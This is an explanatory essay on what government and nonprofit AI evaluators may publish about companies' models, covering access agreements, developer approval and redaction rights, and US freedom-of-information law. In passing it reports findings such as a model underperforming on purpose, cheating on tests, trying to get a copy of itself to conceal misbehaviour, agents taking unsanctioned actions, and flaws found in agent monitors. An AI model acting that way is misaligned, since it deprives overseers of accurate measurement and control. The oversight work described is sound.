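# What public evaluators should be allowed to publish about privately owned AI models

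## What evaluators learn about a model and who has a stake in it

Since 2023, government institutes and a small number of nonprofits have tested private companies' AI models for abilities or behaviour that could do serious harm. They concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The UK government argued in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that outsiders can help verify what companies claim about the safety of their own systems. Developers, the companies that own the models, mostly give these testers access voluntarily, often before release, and attach conditions.

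Suppose an evaluator has had an unreleased model for two weeks and finds, ten days before release, that it gives working help with breaking into a hospital's network if the request is reworded. The evaluator tells the developer, but its access contract forbids it from telling anyone else without the developer's consent. The developer wants time to fix the fault and would prefer to avoid press coverage, while the hospital would want to know immediately. If the model is released with the fault only partly fixed, the evaluator may be the only party outside the company that knows about it.

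The contract in this example is an access agreement, a contract or memorandum that sets what an evaluator receives and what it may say. This one grants pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. A public evaluator is a government testing body or an independent nonprofit that tests models to inform the public. The term excludes a developer's own testing staff and consultants who report only to their client.

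### The evaluators and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Its *About* page reports £66 million a year in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026), the science department that ran the institute in the year to March 2026, reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

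The institute has no legal right to that access. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* that the institute is not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) went further and described the access itself as under threat. Ministers have not moved to change the voluntary system. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology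 developed in other countries if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after a 2023 executive order and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is federally funded, and it too works through voluntary agreements. Its stake in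 the results is mixed because the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers unclassified tests of national security risks, but the centre is also industry's main point of contact in government and is responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Several of the assessments that NIST lists under the centre's name concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The centre could test these models without permission because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

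Only the European Union has given its testers the power to compel access to models. Under the law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's EU AI Office may demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it when the developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate a Union-wide risk. WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm bulletin, reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that this power took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines for companies of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear how much the office can use the power. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even more limited. The power is also investigative and does not extend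 to routine testing of every model before release.

Nonprofits have no legal power to make developers show them anything. The best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), began inside the Alignment Research Center, another research nonprofit, and separated from it in 2023. Its stated mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Its donors include UK AISI, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical assistance.

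Apollo Research is a harder case because it is no longer, strictly speaking, a public evaluator. It specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors are funding a product arm that builds tools for monitoring AI agents, and philanthropy still supports part of the research and governance work. Apollo still tests unreleased models and publishes findings, so its practice is useful evidence of what developers will allow. But it also wants customers among the companies leading agent development, and some of those may own the models it tests.

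### What a developer hands over

Evaluators with the least access use a model as a paying customer does, sending it text through an interface and reading its replies. This is enough to measure a good deal, but it is a poor way to measure danger. A model that is ready for release refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have provided the information.

Evaluators therefore ask for versions with the safeguards removed. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute says that a good test requires both the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse requests. The institute also wants to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. A thief who copied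 the model, or a user who got round its defences, would have something close to the helpful-only version, and the evaluator needs to know what that person could do with it.

Evaluators need separate permission to see a model's raw written reasoning. Current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers commonly show customers only a summary of that text or none of it, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full version. For some findings, the full text may be the best evidence. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would sometimes underperform on purpose to avoid losing capabilities. A low score looks the same whether the model failed or held back, but evaluators can sometimes tell which happened by reading the reasoning.

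Evaluators also learn from the developer's documents and staff. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and for the results of the developer's internal tests so that it can calibrate its own. During 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development and a test of the finished model could not have caught it. In November, Apollo described a four-month pilot with OpenAI along these lines, with six evaluators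 covering training, testing and internal use, and with public reports. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) page now links to the post describing the pilot.

On paper, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) already allows demands for access to source code, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that host it. These demands can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Outside experts who do this work for the Commission are legally required to keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

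An evaluator with deeper access also learns more things that have little to do with safety. Someone who sits in on training for four months learns how the company builds its models and roughly when the next one is due.

### What comes out of a test

The most compact result an evaluator can produce is a score. UK AISI gets many of its scores from exercises in which a model must find hidden text, the "flag", on a target computer, so that software can mark the result. For open questions, a second AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. The institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because such tests do not resemble real use. A percentage alone also does not show which claim it supports, if any. OpenAI, writing about outside evaluations, asks for reports to state whether a test was meant to check if a model can do something, how well a safeguard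 holds, or how several models compare under equal conditions.

Worrying scores lead to more testing. In the scheme that the AI Security Institute describes, the light automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. A surprising result triggers another one to two weeks of partly manual work. Serious cases go on to testing by expert attackers and sometimes trials with human volunteers, which can take several more weeks. During this time the evaluator has alarming results that it cannot yet vouch for. It is therefore likely to confirm the findings that matter most to the public last, close to the release date or after it.

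Readers can check what a score means if they have the transcripts, which record each request and everything the model wrote or did in response. eWeek reported that, across 122 test runs in late July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified no real-world harm from them. That count is worth publishing, but readers also need the transcripts, or at least a careful account of them, to tell whether an agent strayed over a badly marked boundary or worked around a clear one.

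An evaluator may also describe specific weaknesses, such as a type of attack that defeats a safeguard. These findings help the developer most because its engineers can act on them at once.

Finally, evaluators may form an overall judgement of risk. UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe, but evaluators do give more modest verdicts, as METR does when it reviews a developer's risk report. Some verdicts concern the whole field. In late November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.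 That judgement names no product, but when a verdict concerns a single unreleased model, the model's owner may object.

Readers usually first see these results in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about its own model. The developer chooses which tests to describe and may condense an outside evaluator's work to a few paragraphs. An evaluator's own report gives its methods and conclusions in its own words, within the limits of its access agreement. The two can appear together. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, Apollo Research, which had tested the model, published a paper with fuller explanations and additional results, according to its *18-month update* (2024).

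### Four reasons for silence

Evaluators hold some things back without any developer asking them to. Their reasons protect different people, and some last much longer than others.

Developers have a commercial interest in keeping some of what evaluators learn secret. Before a model is released, even knowing that it is being tested can be valuable to a competitor. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. UK AISI likewise gives a codename to each main company and another to each pre-release test. Much of this secrecy ends on release day, when the model's existence and general abilities become public, but training methods stay commercially sensitive for longer.

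**Hazardous detail** is information that would help someone cause harm, and withholding it protects the people who might be hurt. UK AISI counts its methods for drawing out harmful capabilities and removing safeguards as sensitive information. Such information becomes more dangerous once a model is released, because anyone with an account can then try the method. An evaluator can often report that a weakness exists, and how serious it is, without publishing how to exploit it.

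**National security** is mostly a concern for the government bodies. They use what the state knows about real attackers to judge whether a model would help one, and UK AISI notes that detailed work of this sort often needs highly sensitive information. The secrecy can also extend to the developer, so a government could in principle know something about a model that the company that built it does not. When UK AISI wrote its *Early lessons*, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings relevant to national security.

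**Protecting the test itself** is the evaluator's own concern. If test questions end up in training data, later models can score well because they were trained on the answers. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, and it looks for ways to share enough to make a result credible without revealing the full method. The European Commission can order a developer to turn off its logging. The evaluator needs to hide the questions from the developer above all, but a developer that cannot see them has less reason to accept a bad score, and the public has to take a good score on trust.

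## What access agreements have let evaluators publish

Developers and evaluators seldom publish their access agreements. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from METR, which explains in notes to many of its reports what the company could stop, change or remove. The notes paraphrase the contracts and do not cover all of METR's work, but they show that terms vary widely between engagements.

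The basic clause is confidentiality, usually set out in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the evaluator to share what it learns without permission. An approval right goes further by letting the developer stop or change a publication. A notice period is weaker, since the developer may comment on a draft but cannot veto it. A right of redaction lets the developer remove only its own non-public information. Some developers have also had a right to withdraw partway through the work.

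Access agreements don't restrict what evaluators publish about models they can obtain without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three, all on open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, had no company involvement. To evaluate American companies' unreleased models, METR has had to accept terms.

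### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR's first tests of company models, on GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, took place entirely under NDAs. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it later asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

By August 2025, METR could publish its own long report and disclose the conditions attached to it. OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the cuts on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August, and details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist".

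The checklist contains assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm because testing alone cannot establish them. In the version METR later used with Anthropic, one assumption was that nobody had trained the model to silently lose a dangerous ability, and another was that METR was seeing the model's raw reasoning, not a summary. An evaluator's conclusions can depend heavily on the developer's answers, and readers who cannot see those answers have to trust both them and the evaluator's interpretation. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a report of this kind, which METR did not intend as formal oversight.

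The terms were much the same in June 2026, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR explained in a footnote that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property but would not rule on conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

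METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. This freedom has limited value, because other researchers can gather much of the same evidence once a model is on sale. OpenAI's legal power over publication covered material that METR had only because OpenAI supplied it, including a "railfree" version of the model, the raw text of its reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk and accounts of incidents inside the company.

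OpenAI nonetheless approved some unwelcome findings. METR reported that it had caught the model cheating on test tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and that the cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. It also disclosed that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The informal understanding seems to have held. But METR's overall verdict was mild, since it did not think the model could fully automate AI research and found OpenAI's ability to catch such behaviour reassuring. OpenAI had little reason to use its legal power against a report like that, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would treat a damning one.

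### Four companies without a veto

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May 2026, but none had a right to approve its publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

The companies kept control over their own information. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public facts about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. They could comment on the draft but could not block publication, and METR made minor corrections and added some information in response.

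Any of the companies could also have left silently any time before approving the release of non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's view of it and then dropped out. The published list of participants does not show whether any other company did so. This is a serious weakness in an assessment of a whole industry, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave.

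METR opened the report with a redaction statement, an evaluator's public note on whether omitted material would have affected its conclusions. It stated that no redacted information was important to those conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been cut without any mention in the report.

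The redaction statement can still be accurate, since a conclusion may hold without some of its supporting detail. But it helps only readers who take METR's conclusion on trust. Readers who want to weigh the evidence themselves cannot tell which parts of the argument had more support before the redactions.

### Reviewing what Anthropic wrote about itself

Anthropic has also had METR review the company's own reports on the risks its models pose. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer who has both the full and public versions of a report can tell readers about the differences between them, which someone testing a model from outside cannot do.

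The first review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and its proposed cuts in August 2025, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything missing mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

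The cuts were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, how one generation of models differs from another, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR agreed that the details were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought publishing them would do little or nothing for safety.

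One group of cuts did matter to METR's assessment, because Anthropic had relied partly on the removed information to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, to Opus 4. METR recommended that the company summarise what it had taken out. Readers of the final report then learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The estimate stayed private, and METR disclosed that it could not verify the figure directly. This is a useful compromise because readers learn what kind of evidence is missing and which claim depends on it, while competitors do not get the number.

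Under a mutual NDA, Anthropic also had a right to review METR's document before publication, with an informal understanding that it would check only for leaks of confidential information. It made no changes. Anthropic released METR's review alongside an internal review and its own report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

This time METR could print the full assurance checklist, but not Anthropic's answers. It did report that one answer had changed. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also disclosed that, by the time it published, it had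 interviewed only one employee to check the answers.

Readers learned less about disagreements that the two sides settled before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, after Anthropic had dealt with many of the original points. The exchange probably improved the report, but it also made the company's first attempt look better than it was.

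In 2026 METR began publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions of a developer's report. It reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 separately, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It recommended the first review, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also reported that Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

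In May, METR (2026) published the next review, which was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the use of AI to develop more capable AI. For this review, METR used a version of the report with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Under these terms, an evaluator can evidently tell the public that a developer's argument is inadequate, even after seeing a good deal of confidential material.

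### More access and heavier redaction

In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access resembling an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

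Press accounts of the terms differed in emphasis but are compatible. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six METR employees could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. METR's next publications made the practical difference between a veto and a redaction right much clearer.

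On 20 October METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions. METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

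METR had secured one protection in return. Under a transparency approach it had published in October, it could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

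METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful, because a second group of experts might have reached a different conclusion but could not examine the evidence. Readers could more easily have accepted METR's summary if the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation.

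The same access also allowed METR to correct the public record. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

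METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that research was running 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, but it allowed this discrepancy to be published. A company with a redaction right can therefore let some embarrassing findings through, though Anthropic still decided whether the underlying figures could be released.

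The table compares the terms of these engagements. "Unclear" means that the public accounts above do not settle the point.

| Clause | OpenAI model tests, 2025 and 2026 | First Anthropic review, October 2025 | Four-company report, May 2026 | Anthropic research assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Standard NDA | Mutual NDA | Each company controls release of its non-public information | Anthropic controls release of its non-public information |
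| Approval right | Yes | Publication review, with no changes made | None over the public report | No veto over conclusions |
| Notice period | Unclear | Unclear | One week | Unclear |
| Redaction | Through the approval process | Through publication review | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information |
| Disclosure of cuts | METR staff listed the GPT-5 cuts | METR assessed the cuts to Anthropic's report | Only where METR judged them highly relevant | METR may disclose cuts and their significance |
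| Right to withdraw | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, silently, before approving disclosures | Unclear |
| Comparisons | Unclear | Unclear | METR chose to avoid them | Unclear |

### Restraint without a contract

In the four-company report, METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the participants on capabilities or safety, though it has not described any clause requiring this. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions.

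Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, and METR stood by its conclusions. But if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, the report would be biased towards the companies even though every sentence in it was accurate. Readers can't check this, because the text doesn't show which claims were cut, flattering or not.

METR also restricts what its staff say between reports. Under its confidentiality policy as of February 2026, staff must base any comments about developers only on public evidence and make clear that they are doing so. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks some component, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at a set of tasks. METR asks them to avoid blanket claims outside official communications, such as that no company has anything close to a given capability.

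A well-informed person can reveal a secret without stating it. An expert who has just tested three unreleased models and publicly declares that no model can do a certain task implies that those three can't. METR warns staff that even confirming they lack access to a model can give information away by exclusion. It also warns that forecasts on public prediction markets can reveal information when the forecaster may have inside knowledge.

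These habits protect METR's standing with every developer, and would probably continue even if one company relaxed its contract. They also have a drawback for the public, because legislators and journalists often want an expert's general impression of where the industry stands, and the people with the best basis for one are instructed not to share it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports fair payment for evaluators, whereas METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. But readers cannot learn from general norms what a particular client may remove. Apollo's paper on OpenAI's o1 contained more results than OpenAI's system card, so the company was evidently willing to let Apollo publish more than the card did. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have insisted on cuts.

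### The British institute's record

UK AISI has not provided comparable notes on its contracts, so readers have to infer its terms from what it has published. In May 2024 it released results for five models without naming them. The results showed what leading models could do and how well their safeguards held up, but a hospital or bank could not use them to choose the safer product.

Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports that named the models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because the models were named, customers could use the findings and other researchers could compare them with their own. In December 2025 the institute returned to less specific reporting, pooling results from more than 30 models to describe trends across the field. It named models again in 2026, for instance in its count of unsanctioned actions by AI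 agents, which identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

This sequence supports only limited conclusions. Pooled results suit a report on trends, and the institute may have chosen anonymity itself while it was still developing its methods. Developers may also have insisted on it. The named reports prove only that an evaluator with voluntary access can publish results under a model's name. They do not show whether the developer had to agree first, or how many other results the institute would have liked to publish. The institute has tested more than 30 models, and only some of them are the subject of a named report. The unpublished results could be routine, or they could include the ones that a developer most wanted to keep private.

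### Terms that remain private

Some contracts are unpublished, including most of the detail of CAISI's agreements with developers, so several practical questions remain open, such as how long the restrictions last. An NDA may still cover, after a model's release, what the evaluator saw in the weeks before. METR was allowed to publish conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended only on information that is now public, but it is unclear whether other evaluators may do the same.

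It is also unclear who decides what counts as hazardous detail. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees, working with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. METR and OpenAI would both have had good reason not to publish the exact methods. They might still disagree about how much to tell the public about the general problem, and whose view would prevail depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen.

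The public notes also deal almost entirely with publication and contain little about private warnings. The evaluator in the hospital example might be willing to delay publication until the developer has fixed the fault, but still want to warn the hospital, either directly or through a government agency. A right to publish conclusions after review might not allow that, and an informal understanding about what the company's lawyers will check in a draft report does not cover it.

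## The view that the developer should approve what is published

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest public statement of this view. Outside testers sign NDAs, and the company says it will "review and approve publications from third-party assessments" to protect confidential information and keep the facts accurate. It names three reports it cleared on these terms, by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It also says payment never depends on the results.

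Anthropic asks for less control than this view would give it, and it has let METR publish criticism that it does not fully accept. Bowman and colleagues noted that the team that produced the company's first sabotage report did not agree with every concern the reviewers raised.

### Why developers want the last word

The case for developer approval starts with ownership. The developer paid to build the model, and before release nobody outside the company is normally entitled to see it. Because the evaluator could not otherwise get access, the developer may set conditions on it.

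OpenAI's published contract excerpts apply this reasoning broadly. Testers may use their work in non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. The company's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs, and any work that a tester creates or discovers by using them. The finding in the hospital example would therefore be the developer's confidential information, even though the evaluator made it. One excerpt, however, ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lifts restrictions on research results from the public version. Results from other versions, presumably including the helpful-only models that evaluators most need, stay restricted for longer.

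Developers also worry that a report will reveal more than its writer intends. Competitors can infer from a test of a previously unknown model that a release may be near, and from a sudden jump in scores that some change in training has worked. Anthropic cites this kind of commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse as its two reasons for redaction. In its February 2026 risk report, it removed an entire appendix, including the appendix's title. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, warns in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people defeat them, and that outsiders may be unable to replicate some tests exactly without seeing sensitive intellectual property.

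Evaluators can also be wrong. They often have a few weeks with an unfamiliar system, and the Forum points out that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, and a scoring method can have an unnoticed bias. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks assessors to disclose which tools the model had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. An evaluator that set up the tools badly could report that a dangerous model is harmless, or the reverse. The developer's engineers are the people most likely to spot the mistake.

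Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A false report that one of its models has a dangerous ability could now cost shareholders money within minutes, and a correction the next day would not help those who had already sold.

The last argument is that developer approval serves the public, because a company that cannot control what evaluators publish may show them less, and their reports would then be based on poorer evidence. The company could offer only the version of the model it plans to release, withhold the model's raw reasoning and stop its staff from answering questions. Developers in Britain and the United States give access voluntarily, so they could do all of this without breaking any law.

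### The American law behind the view

American law already protects much of what companies show the government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets. The exemption also covers a much larger class of information, namely privileged or confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies.

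In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington limited the term **trade secret** to confidential plans, recipes, methods and equipment for making a product. They must also have commercial value and have taken innovation or substantial effort to develop. The Department of Justice explains in its guide to the exemption that the secret must relate directly to the production process. In 2001 the same court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they described only the finished product. By that reasoning, a recipe for training a model is a trade secret, but the model's score on a hacking test is not.

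The score might still be confidential commercial information. Courts read "commercial" broadly, to cover most information in which a company has a business interest, although one trial court held that possible damage to a company's reputation does not by itself make information commercial. Courts have found it harder to settle what makes information confidential. Under the leading test from 1974, information was confidential if its release would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future.

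The Supreme Court abandoned that test in a case about food stamps. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual retailers took in through the programme. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), retailers customarily kept these figures private, and the government had long promised secrecy to persuade them to take part. SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* reports that six justices sided with the retailers and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy, and nobody has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The court did not decide whether the assurance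 is essential.

This ruling changed less for AI testing than it might seem to. Since 1992, when companies provided information voluntarily, the Washington appeals court had already asked only whether they customarily kept it private, and American developers provide their models voluntarily. A separate FOIA rule has also partly restored the need to show harm, because an agency must foresee damage from disclosure before it withholds anything. The federal trial court in Washington has asked agencies to explain how release would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects, for instance by causing genuine harm to the company's business.

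An agency can also prevent a claim of confidentiality by telling companies in advance that it will publish what they submit, but it has to say so explicitly. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a passengers' group requested the documents that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had used in deciding to let the aircraft fly again. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", and the head of the FAA had also promised transparency. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Tatel (2023) ruled that such general statements did not commit anyone to releasing these documents. A developer's general promises to be open about safety would probably not commit anyone to releasing its documents either.

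Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information, but the *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose certain business information without legal authority. The act covers what they learn about matters such as a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, whether through their jobs or from "any examination or investigation". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must lose their jobs.

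A CAISI staff member who is unsure whether a finding falls under the Act therefore has a strong personal reason to keep quiet. The Act also covers some private-sector employees on assignment to a federal agency, but not METR's staff when they are working for METR, or British officials. Developers rely on contracts to restrain those two groups.

### Who is the source of a score that the government measured?

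Suppose CAISI borrows an unreleased model and tests it on CAISI's own computers with 100 hacking tasks that CAISI staff wrote. The model completes 62. A newspaper requests the score under FOIA, and the developer objects. The score is probably commercial information rather than a trade secret, and the developer keeps such figures private and was promised confidentiality. Exemption 4 then depends on whether the government "obtained" the score from the developer. *Food Marketing Institute*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, stresses that courts must settle this point before they consider confidentiality.

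The closest precedent supports release. In the 1960s the Veterans Administration (VA) tested hearing aids that manufacturers supplied free, with help from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Consumers Union, which publishes product tests, asked for the results. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, Judge Croake (1969) held that Exemption 4 did not apply, because the VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside and had produced the data with its own staff and equipment at public expense. He also found that the Trade Secrets Act did not cover the records.

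He ordered the VA to disclose the raw scores but let it withhold the overall rankings, because buyers might have mistaken the top-rated device for the best one for their own hearing loss. He also let it withhold the scoring formula, since manufacturers could have designed hearing aids to do well on the test. An AI evaluator has much the same reason to keep its test questions secret.

A later ruling supports the same reading. When Bloomberg sought details of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, an appeals court held in 2010 that the Federal Reserve had generated the loan records itself. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the court held this even though readers could infer facts about the borrowing banks from the loan terms.

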